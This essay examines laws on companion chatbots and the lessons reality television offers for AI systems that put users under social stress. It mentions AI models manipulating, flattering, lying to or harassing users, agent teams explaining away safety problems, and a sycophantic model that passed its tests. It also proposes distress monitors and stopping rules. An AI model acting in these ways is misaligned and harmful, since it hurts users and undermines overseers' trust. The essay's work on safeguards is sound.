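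Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. An operator must either establish each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. If it admits children, it must assess the risks in the chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation" before release, reduce the risks it finds, and submit to independent audits. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day.

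Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a chatbot must also be kept from discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions or expressing romantic interest when the user is a child. Several of the replies to farewells that De Freitas and colleagues collected would break these rules if the user were 15, but the rules do not apply to adults.

Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to cause "physical or severe emotional harm to others". This duty would apply if Omar and Priya were both 15 and the host had urged him to humiliate her. The risk assessment is narrower, because it concerns harm caused by a child's own use of the chatbot. It may not cover a girl whose classmate bullies her on a chatbot's advice if she has never used the chatbot herself. She could still report what happened, since operators must give third parties a way to report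 incidents.

Public prosecutors can enforce Adam's Law, and a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue. The law's timing also appears to leave a gap. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, it deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, such as reminders to take a break, but the section that replaces them does not apply for another six months.

New York's new law, which takes effect on the same day, has no such delay. It prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for minors and for anyone whose age the operator has not checked. These include flattery, emotional appeals, encouragement to keep secrets, and unprompted questions about the user's feelings. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the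 destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. Contract terms that waive liability are void, which gives New York teenagers clearer protection than many American reality contestants have.

The ban on unprompted questions about feelings would rule out a favourite technique of television interviewers. An AI host could not ask a 16-year-old whether she felt hurt by what another guest had said. It also could not ask whether she was all right if it noticed that she had gone quiet. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), questions where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

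Neither new law helps much with AI matchmaking, since dating services generally exclude children. Both laws also exempt chatbots that a business provides only to its own staff, so neither would cover an AI that plays a furious customer in workplace training.

### The Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is unusual in applying most readily to services that put people in contact with each other. It covers search services and "user-to-user" services, on which people can encounter content from other users. The Act normally covers a dating app or a group chat, but often not a private conversation with a chatbot. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) describes standalone chatbots as outside the Act as of February 2026. That month Ofcom, which enforces the Act, continued to investigate the social network X but decided not to investigate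 xAI over its standalone Grok app, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow.

The law would therefore cover Roundtable's group chat more easily than a private companion such as Ani. The company would have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including threats and harassment, and consider how its algorithms contribute to that risk. If children were likely to use the chat, the company would also have to protect them from bullying. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

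But the Act mainly covers what users post. It treats a bot as a user only if the service's provider does not control it. The host's lie to Omar is therefore probably not user content, although Omar's reply to Priya is. If that reply is merely cruel and both are adults, it is usually legal, in which case the duty to reduce illegal content does not apply.

The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, lets ministers extend the regime. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that they can make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. During the debate on the power, a member of the House of Lords complained that it did not define a chatbot and dealt only with illegal content (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)). The member also pointed out that the police do not regard a chatbot as a person, so a child entrapped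 by one has no perpetrator to report. A broader power would have let ministers deal with lawful provocation too, but it would also have given them more control over lawful speech.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

People harmed by an AI system can also rely on older law, as Megan Garcia did in the leading American case. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. Garcia sued the company behind the app, its founders and Google, alleging that the app was designed to manipulate users and that a chatbot had presented itself as a real person and a lover. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death, defective product design, unfair trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

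The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Google said it had not created, designed or managed the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead. According to Futurism, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She dismissed the claim of intentionally inflicted distress because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough, as MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports.

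Conway's most useful ruling was that the app was a product so far as the claims arose "from defects in the Character A.I. app rather than ideas or expressions", according to the order quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if the injured person can't prove carelessness, but courts have been reluctant to treat words and ideas as products. Under the ruling, someone could sue over how the app worked, if not over a character's opinions.

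This distinction could help people whom software has put in a stressful situation. A rule that pairs guests who are likely to fight is part of an app's design rather than an expression of opinion. The host's lie to Omar is harder to classify, because the lie is an expression but the training that rewarded it is part of the design. Priya would also need to show an injury that the law compensates, which is difficult without physical harm.

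The ruling decided only that the case could continue. Conway had to assume Garcia's allegations were true. The parties settled in January 2026, on undisclosed terms, before a jury could consider whether the app had caused or contributed to the death. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

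### Proposals in Congress

Several federal proposals would make developers more responsible, but none was law by early December 2026. In September, senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) calls this a "duty of care". It would be a regulatory duty, enforced by an official, and the senators were mainly thinking of catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws. That could have put the New York and California rules at risk.

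Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, took a different approach in October with her CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as one of three major proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws.

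Much would depend on who counts as a third party. Priya might not if she had accepted Roundtable's terms to join the chat, but an absent neighbour whom the host slandered probably would. The meaning of "unintended" could also be disputed, because a developer might argue that a model rewarded for provoking people had done exactly what Roundtable intended.

### Do the rules address the situation itself?

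The first AI laws in New York and California dealt mainly with labels, forbidden content and crisis helplines, and largely ignored the design of a stressful situation. Newer protections for children address design more directly. They include a one-hour limit, which restricts how long a situation can last, and a duty to assess the chatbot's design, which could lead a company to change it.

The table applies the texts to five things that Roundtable's host might do. The laws come from different places, so no single user has all of these protections.

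| What the software does | Guests under 18 | Adult guests |
|---|---|---|
| Urges one guest to humiliate another | Adam's Law requires measures against it | The EU ban may apply if it manipulates the guest and significant harm is likely |
| Tells one guest a lie about another | The EU ban applies if significant harm is likely | Same as for children |
| Asks, unprompted, whether a guest feels hurt | New York forbids it | None of these laws specifically forbids it |
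| Keeps a guest talking for three hours | Adam's Law sets a one-hour default limit | New York requires a reminder, if the software is an AI companion |
| Puts two people together because they will argue | Adam's Law may require the operator to assess and reduce the risk, if the software is a companion chatbot | None of these laws clearly forbids it |

The last row is the closest to what a television producer does when planning the seating at dinner. Even for children, the protection depends on whether the software that chooses the pairs also talks to them. Ofcom's rules for broadcasters treat a constructed environment and likely confrontation as reasons to take care of adults, but none of these AI laws has an equivalent. If Roundtable deliberately seated Omar beside Priya, told neither of them anything false, and waited, Priya would probably have to rely on an ordinary negligence claim.

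## Which lessons from television apply to AI?

The law does little to protect adults when software arranges a conflict between them, so their safety depends mainly on how companies design these systems. Nearly all of television's lessons apply to AI, and software could follow some of them more cheaply than a film crew can. The biggest difficulty is that an AI host has no crew who might notice that a scene has gone too far.

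Few authors have compared reality television with AI. *Lana, Alexa, & ChatGPT* (Owens, 2026) likens the virtual host of a Netflix dating show to real digital assistants, but its subject is surveillance. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are morally responsible for foreseeable harm from chatbots, which it compares with novels and video games. Neither work discusses the safeguards that television has developed. Applying those safeguards to AI therefore relies mostly on analogy, and the game used as an example here is invented.

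### A seven-day game with an AI host

Suppose a company sells *Wreckers*, an online game for 12 adults who have never met. They play on their phones for a week, under invented names, as the crew of a sailing ship. Three are secretly wreckers, who are trying to sink the ship. The players vote one person off every evening for six days, and on the seventh day one of the remaining six wins £6,000. An AI host assigns the roles, sets tasks and talks to each player in private.

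The closest television programme is *The Traitors*, in which a few contestants secretly work against the rest. *From Confessional to Comment Section* describes the intense online criticism that followed some of its episodes.

Ofcom's broadcasting rules don't cover *Wreckers*, because it isn't broadcast. But the six reasons Nicolotti Squires gave MPs for taking care are a good first check.

| Reason a participant may be at risk | Does it apply to *Wreckers*? |
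|---|---|
| The person is vulnerable | Unknown before intake, and it may change during the week |
| They are not used to the public eye | Yes for most players, though only 11 others are watching |
| The environment is artificial | Yes: the host controls the roles, the tasks and much of the information |
| The press and social media are likely to take an interest | No, unless the company or a player publishes the chats |
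| Conflict or emotional challenge is a key element | Yes: players lie to one another and vote one another off |
| Participants have to deal with private matters | The rules don't require it, but people may confide in the host |

For a broadcaster, one of these reasons can be enough, and at least two clearly apply here. But Ofcom wrote the list for programmes, and it leaves out what is new about the host. The host can pressure one player in a conversation the other 11 never see, using something she told it the night before, and it can do this in 1,000 games at once.

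### No crew, but complete records

Television has had "AI" hosts for years, but people operated them. On *Too Hot to Handle*, contestants lose prize money if they kiss or have sex, and a virtual assistant called Lana enforces the rules. Owens points out that producers scripted everything Lana said and were always on set. Players on *The Circle* appear to dictate their messages to an intelligent voice system, but Vice reported that, according to the show's creator, producers typed them out. If a player broke down while talking to either system, a person would probably hear, but perhaps nobody would in *Wreckers*.

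Tired crews on insecure contracts are an imperfect safeguard, but one person's unease can be enough to stop a harmful situation. In McDermott's account of the Stanford prison experiment, Philip Zimbardo was both the prison's superintendent, who had to keep it going, and the lead investigator, who was supposed to stop it if necessary. His partner, the psychologist Christina Maslach, saw what the guards were doing, told him she was seriously alarmed, and was instrumental in stopping the study. A private online game has no visitors who could raise the alarm as she did.

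Software can check on every player each hour without getting tired, and it can keep a full record. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes a platform that ran 1,080 secret-role games. In one set of 200, it logged 11,724 decisions and leaked no player's role. The players were all AI agents, so the test covered secrecy and stability, not distress. Still, a log like this would help a player with a complaint, since contestants on television usually have much less evidence than the producer. The company would have to give the player a copy, because otherwise it would control the only evidence against it.

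The lack of a broadcast also removes some of the worst harm. No editor can make a player look like a villain, and millions of strangers can't abuse her for a bad decision. But it removes scrutiny too, because only the player sees a cruel private message, while any viewer can complain about a cruel scene on television.

### Foreseeing the stress

The lesson that foreseeable stress creates responsibility applies to AI with little change. Voinea and colleagues start from a minimal duty to avoid contributing to harm that a reasonably prudent person could foresee. A company can predict that some users will become too attached to a chatbot, even if it can't predict which ones. Unlike a novelist whose book is already out, it can also watch how people use the product and change it after release, as Replika did when its companions sexually harassed users.

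Their argument is stronger when more people play. Suppose 1% of players in a game like this become seriously distressed. A television series with 12 contestants would have an 11% chance of seeing at least one case, so a producer might make several series and honestly believe the format was harmless. A company that runs 1,000 games of the same size has 12,000 players and should expect about 120 cases.

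The company's employees chose what to reward the host for, as they did with the earlier app that pairs strangers. That remains true even if the company replies that no employee chose any particular provocation.

### Intake and disclosure

Reicher and Haslam chose the 15 men for the BBC Prison Study from 332 applicants, using psychological tests, a weekend of assessment by clinical psychologists, medical and character references, and police checks. No company would do this for 12,000 players, but it could afford a questionnaire, a short call with a trained person, and an hour-long practice game in which the applicant gets voted off. The practice game is probably the most valuable, because a form can't convey how it feels when 11 strangers decide that you are lying. This kind of rehearsal is expensive for television but would cost a software company very little.

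Screening isn't enough, because people can become vulnerable after they pass it. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* uses the term "emergent vulnerabilities", and some of these can develop within a week. A player who was well on Monday may lose her job on Wednesday, or start to rely on the host for company.

Before joining, players would learn what kinds of stress to expect: other people will lie to them, the host will keep secrets and may mislead them about the game, and strangers will vote them off, perhaps unfairly. They would also learn that software will monitor them for signs of distress, and who can see the results.

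Television offers some evidence that people can be told this much and still be surprised. According to Owens, the producers of *Too Hot to Handle* hid Lana from contestants for several hours in the first five seasons, and used a fake host and title in most of those seasons. In the sixth, contestants knew from the start which show they were on, but the producers still surprised them with a second assistant, Bad Lana, who tempted them to break the rules. The sixth season was also the last, though there is no sign that disclosure was the reason.

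### Limits on deception

*Wreckers* depends on lies about who is a wrecker, but the host doesn't have to invent an insult and attribute it to another player, or use someone's divorce to unsettle her. The company could promise that the host will never do either, that all 12 players are human, and that nothing the host tells them about the world outside the game is false.

Players can rely on that promise only if they know which messages belong to the game. The host could send all other messages in a separate colour, and those would always be true. This would also help when something breaks. Reicher and Haslam report that on the second morning of the commune that ended the prison study, breakfast happened to be very poor, and the men wrongly took it as a sign of the experimenters' disapproval. Similarly, if a server fault leaves a player's private message unanswered for an hour, she may conclude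 that the others have found her out. The host could prevent this by telling her about the fault.

Fully disclosing twists in advance would spoil the game. Suppose the host secretly invites a loyal sailor to become a wrecker on the fourth day. If everyone knew this was coming, they would spend the day watching for it. Outside reviewers could approve the twist instead, as the prison study's ethics panel did with planned interventions, according to Times Higher Education's *Experiment in using TV as a science lab for research*. The sailor could also decline without losing anything.

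Reviewing twists in advance is harder when the host is a language model that makes them up as it goes along. The company would have to restrict the host to kinds of event that reviewers had already seen. This would limit improvisation, which is much of the reason for using a language model.

Players also have to renew their consent. If the host asked only the sailor whether she was happy to continue, the question would be a clue, so the app would have to ask all 12 players every morning. Most will soon tap "yes" without thinking, so someone who doesn't work on the game should also phone each player halfway through.

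### Leaving without a penalty

Reality television contracts have imposed fines for leaving. Apps rarely do that, but they can make leaving difficult in other ways. De Freitas and colleagues cite research on companies that make users confirm by email that they want to delete an account, or allow deletion only from a desktop computer. Politeness also makes leaving harder, as it did for the many people in the researchers' own experiment who replied courteously to a clingy companion. A player who wants to leave *Wreckers* should therefore be able to press a button instead of telling the host. The host couldn't respond, and nobody would ask the player why.

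The prize is a less obvious obstacle to leaving. If all players have an equal chance, a place in the game is worth £500 on the first morning and £1,000 on the last, when people are likely to be most tired. The company could pay out the same £6,000 in daily amounts. The six votes leave 11, 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 players, and six people finish the final day, which makes 57 payments of about £105. The finale would be less exciting, but someone who left on the last morning would give up about £105 instead of a one-in-six chance of £6,000.

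Quitting openly could also spoil the game for the others, who might work out the missing player's role. She might stay just to avoid letting them down. To prevent this, the rules could say from the start that on some evenings a storm replaces the vote and washes one player overboard, either because the host drew her name by lot or because she quit. The others would know that both were possible, so the announcement would not deceive them. The host could then rebalance the roles in seconds, whereas a television series that loses a contestant may have to replan a week of filming.

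### Who can stop the game

The person responsible for players' welfare needs the power to stop the game and should not be responsible for its popularity. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o shows what can happen otherwise. Much like a welfare producer with doubts about a popular contestant, some expert testers reported before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Small trials suggested that users liked the update, and the company released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over such concerns, even when user trials look good.

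Other AI agents could do some of the guarding, but adding more of them is not enough. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked single agents and teams of nine to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to balance catching nearly every case against keeping costs down. With the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agents'. With one older model, the gap was about one point. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system for safety problems, and more likely to ignore or explain away those they found.

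Neither having the agents review one another's work nor telling them to report concerns to the agent in charge closed the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any agent's work. The tests used software tasks and only Anthropic models, so the result may not hold for entertainment. But it matches television's experience with welfare staff who can only report their worries to the person running the show.

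In *Wreckers*, a monitoring program separate from the host would watch for distress, and a human welfare lead from outside the commercial team could end any game. *A Generative AI Driven Interactive Narrative Serious Game for Stress Relief* (2026) describes a simpler safeguard. If the game's AI character gives a round a score of zero, the software interrupts play and directs the player to a hospital or mental health service. It also treats everything players type as conversation, never as instructions, which should make its safety rules harder to bypass. But the same AI character both plays with the user and assesses the danger, and a frightened player who receives a referral has to seek that help alone.

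*Wreckers* could use a stricter stopping rule:

| What happens | Response | Who can restart play |
|---|---|---|
| A player presses pause | The host stops contacting her | She can |
| The monitor detects serious distress in one player | Her game pauses, and a person calls within ten minutes | She and the caller together |
| A player talks of suicide or is in danger | Everyone's game pauses, a person calls at once and contacts emergency services if necessary | The welfare lead |
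| Two players are in serious distress on the same day, or one threatens another | Everyone's game pauses | The welfare lead, after reading the log |
| No trained person is available | The game stays paused | Nobody, until someone is |

The last row reverses television's usual default of continuing to film unless somebody objects. Pausing everyone's game could reveal which player caused the pause, so the host would also need to call a few pauses at random.

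The rule depends on having enough people to make the calls. Suppose again that 1% of players become seriously distressed, each on one day. The monitor detects 90% of these cases, but each day it also raises a false alarm about 5% of the players who are fine. If 1,000 games run in the same week, and the monitor keeps checking on players after the others vote them off, it will raise about 4,300 alarms, of which 108 are real. At 15 minutes a call, that is full-time work for about 27 people, or a little over five minutes per player. A company could include this in the price. It would be harder to keep the callers alert when 39 out of 40 calls are unnecessary. The monitor would also miss 12 distressed players, so players need their own pause button.

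### After the game

Once the game is over, the company no longer has a reason to keep secrets. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) describes a game in which school pupils chat with one another and with AI imitations of themselves, then vote on who is human. A final screen reveals everyone's identity. *Wreckers* could likewise reveal the roles, votes and twists, and give each player a record of her own conversations with the host.

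If the other players vote someone off on the first evening, staff can't give her the full explanation immediately without endangering the game, but six days is a long time to wonder which of her new friends lied. She could talk to a member of staff that night and, if she wanted, get the full explanation once the app had cut her contact with the others. Since nobody knows anyone's real name, she would have trouble giving the secret away.

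The reveal may start new quarrels. After the prison study ended, the men stayed for another day of structured debriefing, which was partly meant to overcome hostility between them. *Wreckers* should offer a group call on the eighth day, led by a person because the players may not trust the host by then.

In television, care now has to continue long after filming. A producer writing in Katie Couric Media's *After the Edit* calls the broadcast "the starting line" and asks how long psychological support should last. *Wreckers* has no broadcast to prepare for, so a shorter period may be enough. Software could contact everyone, including those who quit, after a week, a month and six months, and pass worrying answers to a person. These messages should never invite anyone to play again, because a check-in that also advertises the game gives the company a reason to contact people when they are lonely.

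### Adults who want the stress

Many people would enjoy a week of lies and suspicion and may resent a company that keeps asking if they are all right. Consenting adults can usually decide for themselves, as Ofcom accepted for television.

There is some evidence that people can be glad they went through a stressful week. Four years after the prison study, the researchers traced about two thirds of the men. On a scale from 1 to 7, the men averaged 6.9 for being glad they had taken part and 1.3 for still feeling stressed by it, according to Psychology Rocks' *Reciher and Haslam (2006)*. Only about ten people answered, and the missing third may have felt differently. The men had also gone through strict screening and had psychologists watching over them, so their answers are better evidence for stressful games with safeguards than for stressful games in general.

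Most of the safeguards in *Wreckers* give players more control, so the objection applies mainly to turning applicants away and stopping players against their will. The company could refuse only applicants in a crisis, and let everyone else try the practice game and then decide whether to play. A player whom the monitor flags but who tells the caller that she is fine should normally be able to carry on, unless she is in immediate danger. This will sometimes be a mistake, but the monitor raises 39 false alarms for every real one, which is too many to justify overriding an adult's judgment of her own state of mind.

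An adult can accept stress only for herself. If one player enjoys tormenting another, his consent is no reason to let him continue.

### Monitoring and privacy

The objection that monitoring distress invades privacy is partly right. The host has to read the players' messages to run the game, so the monitor would not need to collect anything new. But it would use a week of jokes and accusations to judge someone's mental health, and that judgement is much more sensitive than the messages themselves.

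That judgement would be most dangerous if the host had access to it. A system rewarded for lively conversation could use the information that a player is frightened to frighten her further. The monitor should therefore be able to send the host an instruction to pause, but never the reason. It should not use the phone's camera or microphone, and the company should delete the monitor's assessments when the follow-up ends, unless the player wants to keep them for a complaint. Outsiders would need to inspect the system to confirm that these assessments do not reach the host.

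The company could also ask players how they are feeling. Reicher and Haslam gave the men a seven-question test for depression every day, partly to watch over their welfare. People can lie on such a test, especially if they are afraid of losing their place, but they know what they are revealing. A player who dislikes the monitor could choose the daily questions and a phone call instead.

### Good procedures and bad design

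Coleman's argument that welfare measures can keep risky television formats going applies to every safeguard proposed for *Wreckers*. The company could advertise its monitor and its 27 callers, then make the game crueller. A clean compliance record would not prove that the game was safe. Channel 4 ended *Married at First Sight UK* even though its lawyers had found the welfare protocols compliant. Similarly, OpenAI's flattering model did well on the company's standard tests because none of them measured flattery.

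The best answer to Coleman is to change the game before adding safeguards. *Wreckers* needs secret roles and votes, but it would still work without messages at three in the morning or a host that passes on gossip. The prison study limited hardship in a similar way. Times Higher Education describes its deprivations as more symbolic than material. For example, the prisoners ate worse food than the guards but still had adequate nutrition. In *Wreckers*, a sailor who fails a task could lose her cabin on the ship's plan instead of a night's sleep.

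Software makes it easy to test whether a milder game would be good enough. The company could create a second version in which players who get voted off return as ghosts and keep playing. With the players' agreement, it could assign them to the two versions at random, then compare how many quit, how many needed a call and how they felt six months later. A television producer who makes one series a year could hardly do this. If the ghost version were almost as popular and fewer people regretted playing it, the company would have little excuse for selling the other. Because the company will also learn which version makes more money, it should decide before the trial what result would make it withdraw a version, and let someone else publish the figures.
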